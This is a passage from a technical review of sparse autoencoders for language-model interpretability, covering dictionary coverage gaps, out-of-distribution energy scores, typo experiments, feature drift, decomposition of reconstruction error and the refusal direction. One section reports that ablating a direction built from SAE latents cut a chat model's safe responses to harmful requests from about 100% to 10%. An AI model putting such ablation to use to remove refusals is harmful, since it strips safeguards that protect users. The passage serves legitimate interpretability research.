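| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |
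| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

Silence is strong evidence of a change for a latent that fires once in 100,000 source tokens, and almost no evidence for one that fires once in a million. For the whole dictionary, the number of latents that chance alone would leave silent is

$$\sum_i (1-p_i)^N$$

If 20,000 latents are silent on the target and this sum is 12,000, about 8,000 have become rarer. Bursts also make silence more likely. If a latent fires 20 times in each document where it fires at all, then with ten expected firings it is expected to fire in only half a document on average, and the chance of silence rises from 0.005% to about 61%. Doing the calculation with documents instead of tokens largely fixes this.

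Silent latents are not necessarily a fault, since a latent for recipes should be silent on hospital notes. But, like the fourth latent in the toy example, they take up capacity that a reference dictionary could use for other concepts. A large excess of them is therefore a reason to suspect a gap and train a reference dictionary.

A rare latent that becomes common is harder to interpret. A latent for a drug may fire a thousand times as often on the notes because they mention the drug a thousand times as often, which means the dictionary is working well. It may also fire on other drugs that have no latent of their own. The most direct way to tell is to read the target passages where it fires most strongly and some where it fires weakly.

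### The energy score

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine firing rates with reconstruction error in a single number for each token. They want to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the language model was trained on. Their energy score is

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

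The error term is the squared reconstruction error divided by $s$, the median squared error on the SAE's training data, so it equals 1 for a token with the median error.

The firing term sums the activations, each weighted by the latent's log odds of not firing on training data. The weight is 0 for a latent that fires on half of all tokens, 4.6 for one that fires on 1%, and 11.5 for one that fires once in 100,000 tokens. Suppose a token has twice the typical error and two active latents, one with an activation of 3 and a density of 1%, the other with an activation of 2 and a density of 1 in 100,000. The score is $2 + 3 \times 4.6 + 2 \times 11.5$, or about 39.

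With these weights, the firing term would equal the negative log probability of the whole firing pattern, up to a constant, if activations could only be 0 or 1 and latents fired independently. Real activations vary in strength, so a token that activates the same latents twice as strongly as another has twice the firing term, even though its firing pattern is no more unusual.

Suresh and colleagues' results suggest that the normalisation does not put the two terms on a similar scale, as they intended. The mean energy on training text was 527.9. The formula makes the error term about 1 for a typical token, so nearly all of the energy must come from the firing term, unless a few tokens have enormous errors. A missing concept that activates no latent and raises the error to 10 times its typical size would therefore add only about 9 to the energy. Reporting the error and the firing term separately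 would keep such a gap visible.

### Experiments with typos

It is hard to find text that a large language model has certainly never seen, so Suresh and colleagues trained a small one, an 8-layer version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters. They trained it on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. Each character was a separate token, so a typo could not change how a word split into tokens. They then trained SAEs on the model's residual stream, using the same stories and an L1 penalty. Finally, they put one typo into a chosen share of the words by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key or changing the capitalisation.

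At layer 6, the number of different latents that fired at least once in a story grew almost linearly with the share of misspelt words, and it was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. The mean energy at layer 6 rose from 527.9 to 568.7, or about 8%, when half the words in otherwise identical text had typos. Changes of style raised it too, to 558.0 on modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare. The energy scores were nearly the same for SAEs trained from different random seeds, which makes sense because the score sums over all latents.

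The next table compares the energy score with two common scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average, relative to the normal spread in each direction. The AUC is the probability that a text with typos scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score | AUC, 20% typos | AUC, 80% typos | Correlation with energy, 20% | Correlation with energy, 80% |
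|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 | | |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 | −0.07 | 0.66 |

At 20% typos the correlations stay below 0.09 in size, which Suresh and colleagues treat as a sign that the energy score measures something distinct. This holds only for the mild shift, since at 80% typos the energy score and Mahalanobis distance largely agree. Both detect the typos almost perfectly at that level, so using a dictionary has little advantage. A practical detector can flag any text whose energy is more than two standard deviations above the clean mean. At 80% typos this classified 97.7% of clean texts and 99.8% of misspelt ones correctly. The best threshold depends on the type and strength of the shift, which nobody knows in advance for a new domain.

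The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data contained plenty of typos. With a public SAE, the mean energy of the stories rose from 771.8 to 858.9 at 80% typos, but the two distributions overlapped more than in the small model. On a version of the MMLU question-answering benchmark designed to avoid contamination, typos in 75% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and raised the number of active latents by about 10%.

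These experiments use only SAEs trained with an L1 penalty because they need the number of active latents to vary. A TopK dictionary fixes this number at $k$ for each token, so the per-token signal is lost. It could still activate more distinct latents over a whole text, since each token can use a different set of $k$, but Suresh and colleagues did not test this.

### Spurious concepts or a missing latent?

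Suresh and colleagues conclude that typos make the language model represent concepts unrelated to the text. The falling accuracy is consistent with this, since representing irrelevant concepts should make the model's answers worse.

But the dictionary could also cause the extra latents to fire. Suppose the model represents "this word is misspelt" with a strength of 3 along a direction that has no latent. If ten latents for unrelated concepts have encoder directions with a cosine of 0.3 to it and thresholds of 0.5, each receives an input of 0.9, so ten extra latents fire for one added concept. The reconstruction may even be fairly good, because ten poorly aligned directions can together approximate the missing one.

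The type of dictionary may make this worse. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *Sparsity as a Key* that an L1 penalty does not guarantee sparsity on every input, so an SAE trained with one may respond to new kinds of input with weak activations spread over many latents. They give this as a reason for preferring TopK but do not test it directly. If they are right, some of the 30% may consist of activations too weak to mean much.

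The TinyStories experiment can't separate these explanations, because neither the model nor the SAE was trained on text with typos. The rise in reconstruction error is some evidence for a gap in the dictionary. If the model were only activating familiar concepts in the wrong places, the SAE should have directions for them and reconstruct them about as well as usual. But this evidence is weak, because shrinkage also adds more error when more latents are active.

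A reference dictionary would largely settle whether the old SAE uses more latents on misspelt text because it lacks the right ones or because the model's activations contain more features. One could keep the language model fixed, train a new SAE of the same size on its activations for a mixture of clean and misspelt stories, and count the latents active on each kind of story at equal reconstruction error. If the old SAE uses 30% more latents on misspelt text and the reference uses only 3% more, most of the increase came from missing latents. If the reference uses 28% more, the activations do contain more features.

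Even then, the additional concepts might not be spurious, and they might not affect what the model does. Testing this requires an intervention, such as removing the extra latents' contributions from the activation and checking whether the model's predictions move closer to those on the clean text.

The closest Suresh and colleagues come to such an intervention is fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B so that its latent activations on reading passages with speech-recognition errors moved towards those on the clean versions. The share of questions it answered exactly right rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the faulty passages, but also from 60.0% to 67.9% on clean ones. Most of the gain was therefore not specific to the errors, so it doesn't show that extra latents had been misleading the model. Separately, they use the energy score to choose training examples.

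### Dictionaries as detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Several groups have built detectors that depend on which latents fire, and these also work with TopK dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on several layers of image classifiers and stored the average latent activations for each image class. They score a new image by the cosine similarity between its latent activations and the average for its predicted class, averaged over the layers. A low score means the image is probably unfamiliar.

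With a vision transformer, the detector had an average AUC of 0.924 over eight datasets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, its lead was much smaller, at 0.896 to 0.893.

Karmacharya and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to describe the latents in words and judge whether the most active ones fitted the image. The descriptions fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, especially in later layers. As with the typos, this could mean either that the classifier itself mistakes unfamiliar objects for familiar ones, or that the SAE has no suitable latent and activates the nearest one it has.

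Using a TopK SAE trained on ImageNet, Oh and colleagues found that unfamiliar images activated the characteristic latents of the class that the classifier assigned them to, but more weakly, and with their activation spread more evenly. Density can miss this change because a latent at half its usual strength still counts as active. Comparing mean activation when active, alongside density, would reveal it.

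In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built a detector for text from public Gemma 2 SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. It discards latents that fire very often, because these carry little information about the subject, and keeps the ten most active of the rest at each layer. It learns from examples of one domain which latents in each layer tend to follow which latents in the layer before. Text with unusual transitions gets a high score.

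On news articles, the smaller Gemma model separated one topic from the other three with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.98, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for a standard method that compares a language model with a copy fine-tuned on the domain. The standard method was better when the other text came from different datasets. It was also better on CLINC150, a set of requests with 150 narrowly defined purposes, where its AUC was 0.87 and the dictionary's was 0.74. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the failure on CLINC150 to latents that are coarser than the distinctions between requests. That would be a coverage problem, but keeping only ten latents per layer could also have discarded the distinctions. They did not try a larger dictionary, which would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

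Successful detection is not evidence of a coverage gap. Shaheen and Mendelson's detector can tell business news from sport because the dictionary has suitable latents for both. If a dictionary covered hospital notes perfectly, they would be very easy to distinguish from web text, because hundreds of medical latents that normally don't fire would fire. Detection scores show whether the inputs differ from a chosen set of examples, but not how much a better dictionary could add, which is the coverage gap.

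### Feature drift

Fine-tuning the language model can also change firing patterns. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing concepts are active and adds few new ones. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and $k = 100$ on the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three layers each, then applied these SAEs to the chat versions.

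Moving from web text to chat text increased the FVU by about 5%, and moving from the base model's activations to the chat model's added 2–3%. Altogether, the base SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. This coverage gap is small but probably underestimated, because the chat SAEs trained on 0.5 billion tokens and the base SAEs on 2 billion. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the amount of conversation in their original training data.

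They ran the same 10 million tokens of web text through the base and chat versions of each model. They kept only tokens where the two versions' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, they measured the overlap between the latents active in the two versions, dividing the number active in both by the number active in either. The overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5, so with 100 active latents per token, the two versions shared about 18 to 67 of them.

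On the same tokens, the SAE's reconstruction error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the base and chat activations, so the SAE captured some of what fine-tuning had changed. This is a fairly weak test of coverage, because Galichin and colleagues selected tokens for which that distance was large. Their argument that low overlap reflects a reallocation of latents rather than poor coverage also relies on the small average loss over all tokens, but the loss on the 13–17% that changed most could be considerably larger.

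Still, the result shows that firing patterns can change substantially while reconstruction remains nearly as good. L0 was 100 throughout, so it could not have revealed the change. A latent's density could also stay the same if the latent fires on 1% of tokens before and after fine-tuning, but on different ones. Comparing the same tokens in both versions of the model avoids this problem, but it is possible only when the model has changed and the text has not.

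Galichin and colleagues tested their explanation on refusals in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. For each version of the model, they picked the 64 latents whose activation rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. The two sets shared only 5 latents, although both came from the same SAE. Removing a direction built from the chat version's 64 latents cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, about the same effect as removing the true refusal direction.

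Latents from the base SAE captured something that the chat model uses to refuse. But the direction built from them had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, which leaves about 74% of its squared length unexplained. A larger selection of latents might have come closer. If not, the SAE has a substantial gap for this direction.

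## The predictable part of the error

A dictionary's error vector, $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$, contains whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Reconstruction error uses only the average squared length of this vector, and firing rates ignore it. But the vector also has a direction, which depends on the activation. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) showed that a linear function of the activation can predict much of the error vector. "Dark matter" is their term for what an SAE leaves unexplained. If the predictable part consists of concepts that the dictionary has not learned, then measuring that part on hospital notes would show how much more a better dictionary could represent, without anyone having to train one.

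### Three regressions

Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile and kept only the tokens after position 200, because SAEs reconstruct earlier tokens more easily. They fitted each linear regression on 150,000 of the roughly 247,000 remaining activations and tested it on the other 97,000. They scored predictions by R², the share of the variance explained, so an R² of 0.8 means an FVU of 0.2.

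The simplest regression predicts the squared length of the error, or error norm for short:

$$\lVert e(x)\rVert_2^2 \approx a \cdot x + a_0$$

Here $a$ is a vector of learned weights and $a_0$ a constant. This regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error norm, depending on the model and the SAE, with lower values in the first and last few layers. Wider and sparser SAEs had less predictable error norms. Engels and colleagues also tried simpler predictors, such as the activation's length, the number of active latents and the model's loss, which did much worse than the full activation. Token identity did better than the activation in the first few layers and worse after that.

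Another regression predicts the whole error vector, using a learned matrix $B$ with one row for each entry of the error:

$$e(x) \approx Bx + b_0$$

The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, with lower values for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active latents. These figures are averages of the R² over the entries of the error vector. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that such an average is not the share of the total variance that the regression explains. Suppose one entry of the error has a variance of 9 and another has a variance of 1, and the regression explains 80% of the first and 20% of the second. The average R² is 50%, but the regression explains 74% of the total variance.

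The regression splits the error vector into two parts. The linear error is the prediction $Bx + b_0$, and the nonlinear error is everything else. Dividing the size of the nonlinear error by the variance of the activations gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} - Bx - b_0\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

Subtracting the nonlinear FVU from the total FVU gives the amount of linear error. An SAE with a total FVU of 30% and a nonlinear FVU of 16% has 14 percentage points of linear error, which is about 47% of its total error.

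The third regression tests whether small and large SAEs have large errors on the same tokens. It has a single weight, $c$:

$$\lVert e_{\mathrm{large}}(x)\rVert_2^2 \approx c\,\lVert e_{\mathrm{small}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

For SAEs with about 60 active latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a smaller SAE's errors predicted a larger one's errors well, though less well when the sizes were further apart. Small and large SAEs therefore mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. Adding the length of the small SAE's nonlinear error to the regression reduced unexplained variance by up to 5%.

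### What a wider dictionary fixes

At a fixed L0, wider SAEs had a smaller error, and a linear map could predict a smaller share of it. In the middle layers of the Gemma models (layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model), these two changes cancelled out, so the nonlinear FVU stayed about the same across SAE sizes. Almost all of the reduction in error from widening was in the linear part. This also held for individual tokens in a sample of 100. In the other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width. Increasing the number of active latents also reduced it.

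For the SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total FVU as a function of the number of latents, $M$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}$$

| Latents | FVU from the curve |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% |
| 131,072 | 25.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% |
| Unlimited | 18.6% |

Engels and colleagues found that linear and nonlinear error were about equal for an SAE with 16,384 latents, so each accounts for roughly 15.5 points of its FVU. According to the curve, widening the SAE without limit would remove 12.5 points of the linear error, which they attribute to absent concepts (those that have no latent yet). About 3 points of linear error would remain, along with all the nonlinear error.

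Shi and colleagues extrapolated the 18.6% limit beyond the SAEs they measured. They stress that it describes the fitted curve and does not prove that any error is irreducible. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), which fits a similar floor separately for each layer, warns that the wider SAEs in the collection it used also had a different training budget. Some of the apparent effect of width may therefore come from training.

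### Do the two parts differ?

Regression splits any vector into two parts, so Engels and colleagues ran several tests to check whether the split reflects a real difference.

They trained one new SAE on the linear part of the 16,384-latent SAE's error and another on the nonlinear part, using about 100 million tokens. The first had an FVU of about 0.54 and the second about 0.59. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 1,000 random latents from each new SAE and use the descriptions to predict where the latents fire. The predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for latents from the SAE trained on linear error.

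Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. The SAE trained on linear error still left more than half of the variance unexplained, which is a poor result if this error consists mainly of concepts the original SAE hasn't learned. Some of its latents might also not be new concepts, because the matrix $B$ acts on the whole activation, so the linear error contains traces of concepts that the original SAE already represents. A useful control would be to train an SAE on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the linear error, which would show what FVU to expect without sparse concepts.

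The linear and nonlinear parts of the error differed more clearly in the test on error norms. Across 329 SAEs, a linear regression on the activation predicted the squared norm of the linear error notably better than that of the nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately before splicing it into the model. Each part recovered roughly as much of the lost next-token performance as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more than expected for linear error, so nonlinear error isn't harmless noise. *ScopeSAE* instead splits the error by whether it lies along directions that help predict the next token. Adding the helpful part back lowered the loss by 0.111, whereas adding the other part back raised it.

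To test whether the nonlinear error comes from choosing the wrong latents, Engels and colleagues replaced each SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for a good combination of latents. They kept the SAE's directions and allowed the same number of active latents on each token. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear FVU hardly changed.

SAEs for earlier parts of the model were more successful. The outputs of SAEs on the previous layer's residual stream, attention and MLP each explained between 4% and 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so at least some of that error is structured.

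### From "predictable" to "not yet learned"

The case for treating linear error as missing concepts starts from a model of activations. Suppose each concept $i$ has a direction $y_i$ and a strength $s_i$, which is zero on most tokens. The model also allows a dense part, meaning anything that is not a sparse sum of directions. If the dictionary has learned the $m$ most common of $n$ concepts, and we ignore its constant vector, then its error is

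$$e(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} s_i\, y_i}_{\text{absent concepts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \big(s_i\, y_i - f_i(x)\, d_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

Introduced error comes from concepts that the dictionary represents inaccurately, for example with a wrong activation or a slightly wrong direction. The argument depends on five premises.

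1. Apart from the dense part, an activation is a sum of concepts with fixed directions.
2. The dictionary has latents for the common concepts and none for the rare ones.
3. A linear map can read the absent concepts from the activation without mixing them up with the others.
4. A linear map cannot predict the introduced error.
5. Widening the dictionary reduces only linear error, and does so by adding latents for absent concepts.

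Together, these premises imply that linear error consists of absent concepts and the dense part, and that the amount it falls as the dictionary widens measures the absent concepts. Engels and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. The toy example with two latents and three concepts is the ideal case. The error on each token is the third concept, so a matrix that keeps only the third coordinate predicts it perfectly. In real models, each premise is open to doubt.

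If concepts have perpendicular directions and are either absent or present at a fixed strength, a linear regression can predict the squared length of their sum perfectly. In the toy example, a regression that gives the third coordinate a weight of 3 predicts an error of 9 when the third concept is present and 0 otherwise. Prediction gets worse when strengths vary. Engels and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.73 for strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, but their formula has a mistake and the correct value is 0.90.

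The paper reports that a regression on activations could predict their squared length almost perfectly, and treats this as support for the idea that activations are sums of directions. But a large average activation would produce the same result. A single non-sparse Gaussian variable with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 has an R² of 0.995 on this test. The test is more informative for errors, because the SAE's constant vector should remove most of the mean. Symmetric noise centred on zero gives an R² of zero, so the high scores for error norms are evidence that the error is not mainly noise of that kind. But they don't show that the concepts in the error are rare, because a concept present at a fixed strength on half of all tokens would also give a high R².

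Two findings support the premise that SAEs learn common concepts and miss rare ones. Templeton and colleagues found that more frequent concepts are more likely to have a latent, and in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained on artificial data recovered almost only the most frequent concepts. But in the latter experiment, TopK recovered only 43% of all concepts, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. In a simpler version, a BatchTopK SAE had a strong reconstruction score but a matching direction for only 3 of the 3,200 true concepts. If real SAEs behave this way, much of the error comes from common concepts whose latents fit badly, and concepts can't be neatly divided into learned and absent.

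Any linear map that reads absent concepts has to tolerate some interference between concepts. Reading them would be easy if they lay in a subspace of their own, but the directions of a dictionary with 16,384 latents almost certainly span all 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B's activations, which leaves no room for one.

To test whether this matters, Engels and colleagues treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations, since they knew exactly which concepts the reconstructions contained. They hid some latents to imitate concepts missing from the dictionary, then added Gaussian noise to the inputs to imitate the dense part and to the outputs to imitate introduced error. The regression's estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the inputs, and its estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the outputs.

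The method failed on activations built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once. Even without noise, the combined explained variance dipped and then rose as more directions were hidden, when it should have stayed constant. Random directions may be a poor imitation of a language model's concepts. But the successful test used concepts that an SAE had already learned, and the ones it hasn't learned might be harder to separate.

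Error introduced by an SAE can be linear in the activation, as shrinkage shows. If an SAE makes every reconstruction 10% too short but otherwise correct, the error is $0.1x$, which a linear map predicts perfectly. Reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs were about 10% shorter than the activations. Engels and colleagues argue that shrinkage can't explain most of the linear error, because the linear error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation, whereas pure shrinkage would give 1. The 10% may not be shrinkage at all, since a reconstruction that leaves out 19% of the activation's squared length and is otherwise perfect would also be 10% shorter.

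The gradient pursuit result is harder to reconcile with the premise. A better choice of latents should reduce introduced error, yet gradient pursuit reduced almost entirely linear error. Engels and colleagues suggest that pursuit mostly fixes easy linear mistakes such as shrinkage. If so, some introduced error is linear, and attributing all linear error to absent concepts will overestimate how many concepts are absent.

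A fall in error as the dictionary widens may not mean that it has gained absent concepts. In the regime that Michaud and colleagues describe, extra latents represent in finer detail the concepts that already have latents, so the fall in linear error would measure how well the dictionary approximates common concepts. The nonlinear error also stayed constant only in the middle layers.

### Dense subspaces

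A linear map can read a dense subspace from an activation as easily as it can read an absent concept. Suppose the model stores some continuous quantity, such as the position in a sentence, along one direction on nearly every token. If the dictionary ignores that direction, the regression will predict the missing part perfectly, as it does for the third concept in the toy example. But because the quantity is always present, training on new data would not make a sparse dictionary better suited to it. Engels and colleagues say that some subspaces may be hard to learn, and suggest adding a small non-sparse channel to SAEs for them.

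Sun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that dense subspaces exist. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and zeroed the activations within the subspace spanned by its dense latents. A new SAE trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The dense latents therefore come from something in the activations, not from the way SAEs train. Some of them track position in a sentence, paragraph or passage, and others relate to the model's uncertainty about the next token.

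Most dense latents come in pairs with opposite directions, one for positive values and one for negative. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that this is the best solution for a single dense variable under an L1 penalty. Covering 20 dense dimensions this way takes 40 latents, about 20 of which are active on every token. That is a third of the active latents in an SAE with an L0 of 60. The SAE may therefore reach a lower training loss by leaving part of the dense subspace in its error.

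A wider dictionary would hardly reduce error from dense structure. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random Gaussian data and found that error scaled as width to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 activations. Making the dictionary 64 times as wide would therefore leave 85% of the error on the Gaussian data and 34% on the GPT-2 activations. This difference supports the view that linear error that disappears with width comes from sparse structure, and that the remainder could be dense.

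It is unclear how much of the linear error is dense. Sun and colleagues studied directions that SAEs represent at least partly, so their result does not show what remains in the error. They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse concepts. One way to check is to find the main directions of the linear error. If 20 directions contain most of it, and the values along each vary smoothly on nearly every token, the error is more likely a dense subspace. If it is spread over thousands of directions with occasional large values, the dictionary is more likely missing concepts.

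### Applying this to a new domain

Engels and colleagues ran all their experiments on general text from the Pile. No published study appears to have fitted such a regression on one domain and tested it on another, so the uses below are largely untested.

O'Neill and colleagues come closest, since they repeated the analysis on the SAEs they trained on medical text and on Google's general SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, with separate regressions for each SAE. They report that the medical SAEs had less predictable error norms and error vectors, and a higher nonlinear FVU. They conclude that the general SAEs leave out linear structure that the medical ones capture. One would expect these results if the general SAEs' linear error contained medical concepts missing from their dictionaries, but they don't specify which text they used for the regressions.

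It is also unclear whether the nonlinear error rose or fell. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear, which would be true if only the nonlinear share had risen. For example, if a general SAE has 18 points of linear error and 17 of nonlinear error, and a medical one has 4 and 14, the nonlinear share rises from 49% to 78% even though the amount falls. But their formula measures the amount, so a higher value means that training on medical text increased the nonlinear error.

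Low nonlinear error does not show that a dictionary covers a distribution well. Suppose none of a dictionary's latents fire on hospital notes, so it gives every token the same reconstruction. Its error is then the activation minus a constant, which a linear map predicts perfectly, so its nonlinear FVU is zero. Any dictionary that represents something on the notes is likely to have a higher nonlinear FVU.

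For the same reason, linear error is not the coverage gap. In this extreme case, linear error is 100% of the variance, but a reference trained on the notes might still have an FVU of 25%, so the gap would be 75 points. The gap can also include nonlinear error. If latents for unrelated concepts fire on the notes because the right ones are missing, some of the resulting error will be nonlinear, and a reference would avoid much of it.

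The split is still useful for comparing domains. Suppose a dictionary's FVU is 30% on web text, with 14 points of linear error and 16 of nonlinear error, and 42% on hospital notes, with 25 linear and 17 nonlinear. Nearly all of the 12-point rise is linear, so absent concepts are a plausible cause and training a reference is worthwhile. If the rise were nearly all nonlinear, it would make sense to check the encoder first.

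The regression needs plenty of data. For Gemma 2 9B, it fits 3,584 weights for each entry of the error vector. With 5,000 tokens, it would appear to explain about 72% of the variance in pure noise, compared with about 2% with 150,000 tokens. The regression therefore has to be scored on notes it was not fitted to, and all the tokens of one note have to be on the same side of the split.

The error-norm regression can be fit on web text and then applied to the notes. If the actual errors on the notes are much larger than predicted, the notes contain something that did not affect the errors on web text. The regression could also flag tokens that a dictionary reconstructs badly, but this is less useful. It saves little work if the dictionary is available, because computing the actual error takes much less time than running the language model.

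In the toy example, a regression fitted on the source would predict the target errors perfectly, because the third concept occurs on 1% of source tokens. A concept that never occurs in the source would get no reliable weight. Its errors would show up only as failed predictions, so the regression alone can't flag tokens that contain entirely new concepts.

Activations with very large norms can also distort the regression. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) finds a few tokens in each passage whose activation norms are 10 to 100 times those of the rest. At layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, these tokens account for essentially all of the reconstruction error. One is always the first token. Another is usually a digit in the Pile, but in Wikipedia text it is the first real word after a short opening token. A regression fitted with these tokens included would mostly fit their errors, and might not apply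 to another domain. Leaving out the first 200 tokens, as Engels and colleagues did, removes only the ones near the start.

Dorrell offers a way to find repairable error without fitting a regression. It relies on conditions that any dictionary minimising the L1 loss must meet on its own data. One is that no latent may be active only when another is active. Another applies to a missing concept that occurs only when a particular latent is active. The best dictionary would have tilted that latent's direction towards the concept, so finding the concept unchanged in the error means that the dictionary is not the best one for that data. However, even the best dictionary can leave a concept in the error if the concept varies widely while the latents are inactive.

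Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations of the condition on pairs in text like the SAE's training data or in English Wikipedia, but did find violations in French and German Wikipedia and in code. For example, a latent that responds to French loan words in English text was widely active on French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active. The condition on errors also failed on code, most clearly for latents that respond to whitespace in code but to formatting or byte-level information in web text.

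Unlike the regressions, this test has been tried on new domains. But a dictionary can meet the test's conditions and still be far from the best one. Dorrell derived the conditions for an ideal encoder and an L1 penalty, so they may not hold for TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. Dorrell also did not compare the number of violations with the error that retraining removes.

Forecasting is the weakest of the possible uses. One could run several sizes of a public SAE on hospital notes, fit a curve like the one above, and estimate how much error a larger SAE would remove. But the larger SAEs were also trained on web text, so by the frequency rule even they may lack latents for drug names that are rare on the web but common in the notes. The curve can therefore be nearly flat, suggesting that the error is irreducible, even though a dictionary of the same size trained on the notes would remove much of it.

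## Testing for a particular concept

A missing latent for a rare concept barely changes reconstruction error or the other averages over tokens, even if that concept is the reason someone wants to use the dictionary.

Finding a gap in a dictionary's coverage of a rare concept requires looking for the concept itself, because the gap barely changes FVU. Suppose a researcher wants to find out why a chat model refuses some requests. One conversation in a hundred contains a harmful request, each conversation has 500 tokens, and the model represents refusal on five tokens in each harmful conversation. Refusal is then present on one token in 10,000. If it accounts for 20% of the variance on those tokens, a dictionary that misses it completely has an FVU only 0.002 percentage points higher than one that captures it. Changing the random seed can have a larger effect. In *Finding and using interpretable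 latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026), the explained variance of four SAEs that differed only in their seeds varied by about 0.01 points.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues tested SAEs for the concept of refusal in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two SAEs on its residual stream at layer 13 of 24, one on web text from the Pile and one on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with various chat models. Both were ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The web text was in the model's chat format too, with each document presented as a user's instruction.

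The table shows the usual measures for both SAEs, each from 20 passages of 2,048 tokens.

| Trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
| Web text | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Web text | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |

On chat data, the web-text SAE explained about 6 points less variance than the chat SAE and recovered about 1 point less of the loss. It also used more latents per token, so the gap at equal sparsity would be somewhat larger. Still, the web-text SAE appears usable on chat data, with a moderate coverage gap.

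The researchers then tested the two SAEs on the refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions at the last token of the prompt:

$$r = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{harmless}]$$

To see how much of $r$ an SAE captures, they computed the same difference from its reconstructions. The SAE's constant vector cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of latent directions:

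$$\hat{r} = \sum_i c_i\, d_i, \qquad c_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[f_i \mid \text{harmless}]$$

Subtracting $\hat{r}$ from $r$ shows what this test measures:

$$r - \hat{r} = \mathbb{E}[e \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[e \mid \text{harmless}]$$

The score is the relative error, $\lVert r - \hat{r}\rVert^2 / \lVert r \rVert^2$, where $r - \hat{r}$ is the difference between the average error vectors on the two kinds of prompt. Errors unrelated to refusal cancel out in this difference, however large they are. An SAE with an FVU of 25% could therefore reconstruct $r$ perfectly, and one with an FVU of 5% could miss it.

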